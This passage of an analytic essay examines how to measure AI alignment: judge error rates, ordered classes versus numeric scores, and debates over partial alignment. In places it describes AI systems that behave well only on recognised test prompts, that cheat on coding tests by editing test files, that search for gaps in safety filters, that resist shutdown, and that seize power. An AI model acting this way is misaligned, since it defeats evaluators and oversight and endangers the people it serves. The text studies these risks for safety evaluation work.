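When failures are rare, false alarms can easily outnumber them. If 1% of outputs are failures, a judge that catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs will report a failure rate of about 1.8%, and more than half of its flags will be wrong. A tester who knows the judge's detection and false-alarm rates can use them to estimate the true failure rate. Measuring those two rates requires hand-labelled transcripts, and the people labelling them may miss the same subtle failures as the judge. Missed failures also make a result with no flags weaker evidence. If the judge catches 80%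 of failures, zero flags in 800 independent samples rule out failure rates above 0.47% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.37% for a judge that catches every failure.

Organizations that publish such rates try to reduce false alarms and qualify their results. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, revised its automated monitor several times to reduce false alarms and checked it against cheating found by hand. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm every successful cheat it reported, which removes false alarms but doesn't find missed cases. It says its figures show what its tool detected and are not an absolute claim about any model.

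*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways of detecting cheating on programming problems: a language-model judge, hidden tests, and a check for edits to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests added little. In an ambiguous case, such as whether Astra cheated at chess under the original instructions, two careful people could disagree about the rule, and a more accurate judge wouldn't settle their disagreement.

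### Systems that respond differently to tests

A test shows how a system behaves in deployment only if the system treats tests and deployment alike. Tests often contain cues that ordinary use lacks, such as an implausibly convenient chance to misbehave, invented company names or a very tidy file system. If a system behaves differently in response to these cues, the tester may have sampled only its behaviour on inputs that look like tests.

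Suppose a system recognizes 90% of test prompts as tests and always behaves well on those, but misbehaves 3% of the time on everything else. Its measured misbehaviour rate is 0.3%, while its rate in deployment, where nothing looks like a test, is 3%. Taking more samples makes the tester more confident of the 0.3% figure without correcting it, because the error comes from drawing the samples from test prompts instead of deployment.

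A deceptively aligned system would produce this pattern on purpose, but the pattern can also arise without any plan. If safety training used artificial scenarios, good behaviour may have become tied to their style. Tests can also overstate how often a system would misbehave in real work. Kutasov and colleagues suspected that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse on some test prompts because it took them for the opening of a dramatic story.

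A tester can check whether a system behaves differently when it detects a test by running matched versions of a task, with and without cues that suggest a test, and comparing failure rates. If the rates differ, the version closer to real use is the better guide. If they agree, the system may be insensitive to those cues, or it may have recognized both versions as tests from a cue the tester overlooked. Building tests out of real tasks reduces the number of such cues. Sampling from deployment removes the mismatch between tests and real use for the uses it covers, but dangerous opportunities may be too rare there to give a useful count, and any failures will already have affected real users.

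## Choosing between a yes-or-no verdict, ordered classes and a number

After mapping a system's regions and estimating its failure rates, a tester has to choose whether to report a verdict that the system is or isn't aligned, a class on an ordered scale, or a number. Each leaves something out, and how much that matters depends on how people will use the result.

### A yes-or-no verdict

The definition of robust alignment favours a yes-or-no verdict, because a system fails if it has even one real divergence from the base objective. This strictness is useful because it prevents a system that is excellent in 99 regions and disastrous in one from passing on its average. A verdict also suits the decision that usually follows, which is whether to release the system.

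The tester has to fix the criterion in advance, as Großmann (2026) argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. Suppose an AI system had invented the transformer, the network design behind current language models, in 2000. By the standards of the time, it would have done what its developers wanted. If transformers later contributed to severe harm, someone who judged only by consequences would relabel the system as misaligned, although it had not changed. Großmann accepts that developers can state a target explicitly for narrow tasks, for example by limiting an agent to a list of approved actions.

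The main objection to a strict yes-or-no verdict is that it gives almost every system the same label. A network too small to represent the base objective exactly will fail however well its developers train it. People would also fail if the test were exact agreement with each other's values. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points out that an image classifier can be reliable enough for real use even though specially altered pictures that wouldn't fool a person fool it. A strict verdict gives this classifier the same label as one that guesses.

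Testing also can't establish a "yes" for an open-ended system, however many tests it passes, although one failure can prove a "no". Großmann cites a 2026 result by Agarwal that a finite set of observations cannot, in general, certify an alignment property over an unlimited range of inputs. Full access to the system doesn't remove the difficulty. Deciding whether a simple feed-forward network has such a property is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. For systems that can run any program, no procedure always gives the right answer. These are worst-case results, so they don't rule out certifying a particular, restricted system.

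Allowing a few failures makes the verdict more informative, but then someone has to choose the threshold. Kierans, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Misalignment Between Agents*, quote an earlier question about where to draw the line between "not very well aligned" and "misaligned". Where to draw it depends partly on the stakes. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, recommends asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

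For example, suppose tests leave a 2% chance that a cleaning robot will vacuum up something it shouldn't. In a home, that mistake might ruin a $20 plant, an expected loss of 40 cents, which is far less than the robot saves its owner in work. In a laboratory, it might destroy a sample worth $1 million, an expected loss of $20,000. Given the same evidence, only the homeowner should use the robot. A yes-or-no decision about deployment therefore doesn't require a yes-or-no report about alignment. A tester who reports only "aligned" in effect makes that decision for operators whose stakes may be very different.

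### Ordered classes

A few ordered classes are easier to act on than a number, and they don't imply more precision than the evidence supports. People in online forums have proposed several such scales.

One proposal divides alignment into two classes. In "good" alignment, an algorithm helps a person work faster and better without doing anything more dangerous than the person would have done alone. In "even better" alignment, the algorithm tries to maximize a consistent combination of the person's preferences. The argument for separating them is that reliably achieving the first would be a great advance in itself, and researchers could then use those systems to help build the second.

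Someone objected that only the second class concerns values, and that the first is a safety property that might help people reach alignment later. If so, the two classes aren't different amounts of the same thing. A system could share a person's values completely and still take risks for them that they would never take themselves, which would put it in the second, higher class but not the first.

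The boundary of the "good" class is also unclear. Suppose a system considers many actions a human might take and picks one at random from the best tenth. It would be a little better than a typical human and probably about as safe. If it picked from the best millionth, it might choose actions that each look human but together serve some purpose no human had. Confidence in the system should fall as the fraction shrinks, but no particular fraction marks the boundary.

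Another proposal defines classes by the outcomes they rule out. A system may be perfectly aligned, aligned enough not to kill anyone, or aligned enough not to cause human extinction. These classes are ordered, because a system that never kills anyone also never causes extinction. But a single class can include very different systems. A system that sometimes books the wrong flight and one that regularly empties its users' bank accounts could both belong to the second class. In practice, "won't kill anyone" has to mean "is very unlikely to kill anyone", so the scale still needs a probability threshold.

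A longer scheme separates the type of alignment from its degree. The type is a matter of whose wishes a system follows and in what sense, such as what one person literally says, what they meant, what is best for them, or what society as a whole wants. The scheme then describes six forms that alignment could take:

- **Fragile:** the system usually behaves roughly as its developers asked, but often stops doing so in unfamiliar circumstances.
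- **Friendly:** it cares enough about humans to spend resources on their survival and values.
- **Human-level:** it cares about people roughly as much as a typical person does.
- **Strict:** it follows its instructions to the letter.
- **Strawberry:** it could make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells, without causing anything strange or disruptive along the way.
- **Robust:** it reliably acts in ways that lead to good outcomes by human values, even far from its training data.

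The middle entries don't fit in any clear order between the first and last, which look like the ends of a scale, because a strictly aligned system might not care about humans at all and a friendly one might ignore its instructions. One critic complained that the labels describe different sorts of things, since "fragile" refers to an engineering approach and "strict" to a mechanism. Still, keeping type and degree apart is useful. A system that always does exactly what its operator says is strongly aligned with the operator's instructions but may be badly aligned with everyone else's interests. Judgements of pseudo-alignment avoid part of this problem because the base objective is the only target.

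### Whether the three types can be ranked by severity

Proxy, approximate and suboptimality alignment do not form an ordered scale of severity, although their definitions can suggest one. Approximate alignment sounds the mildest because the learned objective is nearly the right function, and suboptimality alignment sounds the worst because the learned objective can be almost anything. The table tests this ordering with three cleaning robots, each of which has the same objective in its mild and severe cases.

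| Robot | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy alignment: values the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor | In a living room, it scatters the dust and sweeps again, which wastes an afternoon | In an operating theatre, it scatters dust during surgery |
| Approximate alignment: values removing dust, but represents fine dust badly | In a hallway, it leaves a thin film on the floor | In a flour mill, it lets fine flour build up until the flour explodes |
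| Suboptimality alignment: wants as few objects in the house as possible, and tidies because it thinks things in cupboards no longer exist | It learns the truth, has no way to destroy anything, and stops tidying | It learns the truth next to a lit fireplace and burns its owner's belongings |

The severe case of approximate alignment is much worse than the mild case of suboptimality alignment, so the type of pseudo-alignment doesn't determine how much harm is done. Ranking the types by their worst possible cases doesn't work either, because in the three-state example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, an objective almost perfectly correlated with the true reward still led to the worst behaviour available.

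The types are useful for identifying what could trigger a failure: a new way to raise the proxy, an input the system represents badly, or a fact it didn't know before. Counting them doesn't help, since the robot with three faults did worse once the proxy was its only remaining fault.

### A number

A number lets developers compare two versions of a system, follow a trend during training, and weigh alignment against cost. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* expresses the hope that better theoretical measures might someday provide provable guarantees about how closely a system is aligned with its base objective. The distances between reward functions are steps in that direction.

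*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes alignment, at a very high level, as the degree of overlap between the ways two agents rank outcomes. An agent whose only desire is to see another agent's desires satisfied is maximally aligned with that agent. It can still act against those desires through a mistaken belief or a lack of ability, so a number measuring this overlap would grade its objectives, not its behaviour. Askell and colleagues call the account vague. They leave open, among other questions, which rankings matter, whose they are, how to combine the rankings of several people, and how to define "overlap" precisely.

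The definition of overlap matters a lot. Suppose a traveller ranks ten itineraries, which make 45 pairs, and overlap means the share of those pairs that a booking system puts in the same order as the traveller.

- One system agrees with the traveller about everything except the traveller's least favourite itinerary, which it puts first. It gets nine pairs wrong, so the overlap is 80%. It books the worst itinerary.
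- Another system puts the right itinerary first and the other nine in reverse order. It gets 36 pairs wrong, so the overlap is 20%. It books the best itinerary.

If the traveller's favourite itinerary sells out, the second system also books the worst one. If the worst one sells out, the first system books the favourite. An overlap score predicts harm only if it gives most weight to the comparisons that will decide the system's choices, and those depend on which options are available.

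Kierans and colleagues propose a different number, which covers any group of humans and AI systems. They divide life into problem areas and calculate, for each area, the probability that two random members of the group have incompatible goals. To get an overall score, they multiply the result for each pair by the geometric mean of the weights that the two members give to the area, then average over all areas. The measure suits mixed pseudo-alignment because a system can count as aligned with its owner in one area and misaligned in another.

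However, the score treats indifference as harmless. Suppose an owner gives houseplants a weight of 1 and a robot gives them 0. The geometric mean is 0, so the plants add nothing to the misalignment score, even if the robot knocks over every one of them while cleaning. If the robot's weight were 0.01, a complete conflict over the plants would still count for only a tenth of its full value. It makes sense to discount issues that one side doesn't care about in a population of people with competing opinions, but a missing goal may be the main problem in an AI system that acts on somebody's behalf.

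### Three systems without a single ranking

The choice of number can reverse a ranking even when everyone agrees on the facts. Suppose a company is choosing between three AI assistants, P, Q and S, and knows how often each fails in every region of use.

| Measure | Share of use | P | Q | S |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure rate on everyday questions | 95% | 1% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Failure rate on purchases | 4.9% | 1% | 0.1% | 20% |
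| Failure rate in medical emergencies | 0.1% | 1% | 50% | 0% |
| Average failure rate | | 1% | 0.15% | 0.98% |
| Failure rate in the worst region | | 1% | 50% | 20% |
| Cost per 1,000 uses, if an emergency failure costs 1,000 times as much as any other | | 20 | 501 | 9.8 |

From best to worst, the assistants rank Q, S, P by average failure rate; P, S, Q by worst region; and S, P, Q by cost.

The yes-or-no verdict on P, Q and S depends on the rule. Only P passes a rule that allows at most 1% failures in any region, only Q passes a limit of 0.5% on average, and only S passes a rule against any failures in emergencies. Classes based on the worst outcome a system rules out would separate S from P and Q, if purchases can't kill anyone. But they would put P and Q in the same class, although Q is fifty times as likely as P to fail in an emergency.

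Small changes in the weights can matter as much as the choice of measure. Q is the best of the three if an emergency failure counts 17 times as much as any other failure, but the worst if it counts 19 times as much. If an emergency failure counts 1,000 times as much as a bad answer to an everyday question, and a bad purchase counts three times as much, P is the best. A company might easily be unsure of its weights by more than these differences.

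Without weights, one assistant is clearly preferable to another only if it is at least as good in every region and better in at least one. None of the three meets this condition against either of the others. Q beats P on everyday questions and purchases but loses in emergencies. S beats both P and Q on everyday questions and in emergencies but loses to both on purchases. The facts therefore give only a partial order, a ranking that leaves some pairs unranked.

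A partial order can still rule options out. Suppose a fourth assistant, T, fails 0.1% of the time on everyday questions, 0.1% on purchases and 1% in emergencies. T is at least as good as P and Q in all three regions, so the company can drop both however it weights the failures. The choice between T and S then depends on how much the company minds bad purchases. If it can stop the assistant from making purchases, S is the best choice under any weights, because it never fails in the other two regions. A company that had seen only the average failure rates would have rejected S.

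This approach rarely produces a winner when there are many regions. If two systems are equally likely to be better in each region, independently, the chance that one of them is better everywhere is 25% with three regions and about 0.2% with ten. So someone eventually has to choose weights for the regions. If testers report the rate for each region along with any total, each operator can apply its own weights.

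### Whether partial alignment gives partly good outcomes

In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that alignment doesn't have to be perfect, and that people who knew what they were doing could in principle build an AI with some tolerance for error. But they expect that "partially aligned" or even "mostly aligned" AIs would probably still be catastrophic. They therefore reject an inference that readers might draw from any scale with a middle, that a system halfway up will produce outcomes that are about half good.

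*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* argues that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't necessarily 95% nice, because many different motives could produce that behaviour. It adds that even values that nearly match human ones might not be enough, since one missing value can ruin the result. Its example is a superintelligence that shares every human value except a preference for novelty, so it finds the best possible day and repeats it forever. The paper doesn't predict this outcome, since anyone able to instil all the other values could probably have prevented the mistake.

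They also distinguish between an AI that has some human values and an AI that has all of them at a low weight. The second might treat people well once it had satisfied its other goals. Whether a low weight helps depends partly on how the value of each goal grows with the resources spent on it. Suppose an AI divides its resources between human flourishing, with 1% of the weight, and paperclips, with 99%. If value grows logarithmically, the AI does best by spending 1% of its resources on human flourishing. If value grows in direct proportion to resources, and a unit of resources produces equal amounts of either, the AI spends nothing on human flourishing. Even a large share may go to the wrong thing if the AI's idea of human flourishing omits something essential.

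Yudkowsky and Soares give many examples of this last problem. An AI that wants "free people getting what they want" might grant every wish until someone wishes for the end of humanity. It might also hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years. Its other preferences could distort this one too. People who want to preserve nature might still remove its most painful parasites, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might similarly want to edit them first.

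One opposing argument relies on trade. An AI can do what a person wants because it shares the person's values, or because it gets something in return. Someone could hire an AI that cares only about paperclips, and it could spend its wages on paperclips. Trying to seize power is risky, and conflict usually wastes resources that both sides could have kept. AIs under a common legal system might also avoid confiscating human property, because they wouldn't want to weaken rules that protect their own. People who make this argument concede that the AIs may still need some cultural assimilation and an inclination to compromise, but with those, the AIs wouldn't need to share human goals exactly.

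Carlsmith, who wrote shortly before taking a job at Anthropic, accepts that if an AI has slightly wrong goals for the long-term future and optimizes extremely hard for them, the result will be roughly worthless by human standards. But he wants developers to build AIs that follow instructions and reject options for going rogue, such as resisting shutdown, rather than an AI that people could trust to run the world. Those motives apply to actions rather than long-term outcomes, and he expects them to tolerate more error.

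Suppose one AI refuses to lie because it values honesty, and another because it values "schmonesty", Carlsmith's name for a slightly different concept. The two concepts agree throughout training but differ in some unusual cases. The second AI will still be safe if they agree in the dangerous situations it meets. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing a cat in an unfamiliar photograph, which takes a less exact concept of a cat than producing the most catlike image possible. Similarly, an honest agent rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than searching for the most honest action.

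A filter can still fail if the system has strong reasons to look for gaps in it. Suppose a filter has a 1% chance of wrongly approving each dangerous plan, independently of the others, and every dangerous plan would serve the system's goal better than any safe one. If the system can think of five dangerous plans, the chance that at least one gets through is about 5%. With 100 plans it is 63%, and with 500 it is over 99%. Carlsmith discusses this problem as "nearest unblocked neighbor". He also worries that the motive to reject dangerous options could be too weak to outweigh the system's other goals.

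Both sides agree that a training process can produce imperfect motives. They disagree about three further assumptions:

- **Options.** Yudkowsky and Soares are describing a superintelligence that can reshape the world and no longer needs people's cooperation. The trade argument assumes that no AI, or small group of AIs, can take over cheaply. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability, whose dangerous options humans can still restrict.
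- **Optimization.** The missing-novelty example requires an AI that pushes its preferred outcome to the limit. Carlsmith's case requires motives that work as filters on actions and are strong enough to constrain whatever long-term goals the AI also has.
- **Change after training.** Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, because it is smarter and has more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to raise an AI's ability only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at that level before giving it more freedom.

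Carlsmith's strongest point is that people have argued for the fragility of value but not for the fragility of corrigibility. Nobody has shown that a slight error in an AI's motives for accepting correction would probably lead to a catastrophic grab for power. But Carlsmith hasn't shown that such errors are harmless either, and he writes that developers should be "trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

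The dispute affects which scale is appropriate. Regional failure rates are a reasonable guide to the harm that an assistant with few options will do. But a score of 95% could mean very little for a system that can search a vast range of outcomes for the one it ranks highest, just as an overlap of 80% meant little for the traveller.

### Whether measuring alignment is circular

LaCroix objects to measuring degrees of alignment for complex tasks. He holds that alignment is always partial and relative to particular people, but that a tester can't measure how far a system's objective departs from the true one without first writing down the true one. Developers use imperfect objective functions precisely because they usually can't do this. If they could reliably measure the gap, they could use that measurement to design a better objective, so measuring the gap presupposes a solution to the problem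 being assessed. LaCroix concludes that measuring misalignment is impossible in principle for sufficiently complex objectives, though he allows that it may be feasible for simple, well-specified tasks.

LaCroix's argument is strong against any claim to have measured agreement with human values in general. It is weaker against a judgement of pseudo-alignment, which compares the learned objective with the base objective. In CoinRun, for example, a tester can see that an agent ignores the coin without deciding what people ultimately want from the game. The learned objective may still be hard to infer, but that is a separate problem. LaCroix's argument mainly concerns what he calls the objectives axis, which he says corresponds roughly to outer alignment.

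Where the base objective gives no clear answer, held-out requirements can serve as a reference. People can often recognize a violation, such as an agent deleting another team's files, without being able to write a complete objective. Each violation they find shows that a gap exists.

Even if we could measure the gap, we might not be able to use the measure to design a better objective. A test can be informative partly because it was held out of training, like the separate audit in *Teaching Claude Why*. A good measure may also be too slow or expensive for training. Experts might spend a month examining one finished system, but they couldn't do that for each of the millions of outputs that training has to score.

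Neither reference covers human intentions as a whole. Großmann separates three difficulties with these intentions: deciding what the target should be, finding out what people want and what an action will cause, and keeping up as the target changes. To illustrate the second, he imagines an AI that helps a drug company optimize a protein interaction. The work seems harmless, but a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a closely related interaction. Whether the AI should have helped depends on facts that nobody knew at the time, so no written requirement could have included them.

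The third difficulty is that AI systems may change the preferences people use to judge them, which can directly corrupt a measurement. Suppose 60% of users approve of how much an assistant decides for them, and a year later 80% do. The assistant may have improved, or its users may have got used to it. Repeating the survey wouldn't separate these explanations. A tester could check both versions of the assistant against last year's written requirements to see whether its behaviour had changed, but this wouldn't show whether those requirements or this year's users were the better guide to what the assistant should do.
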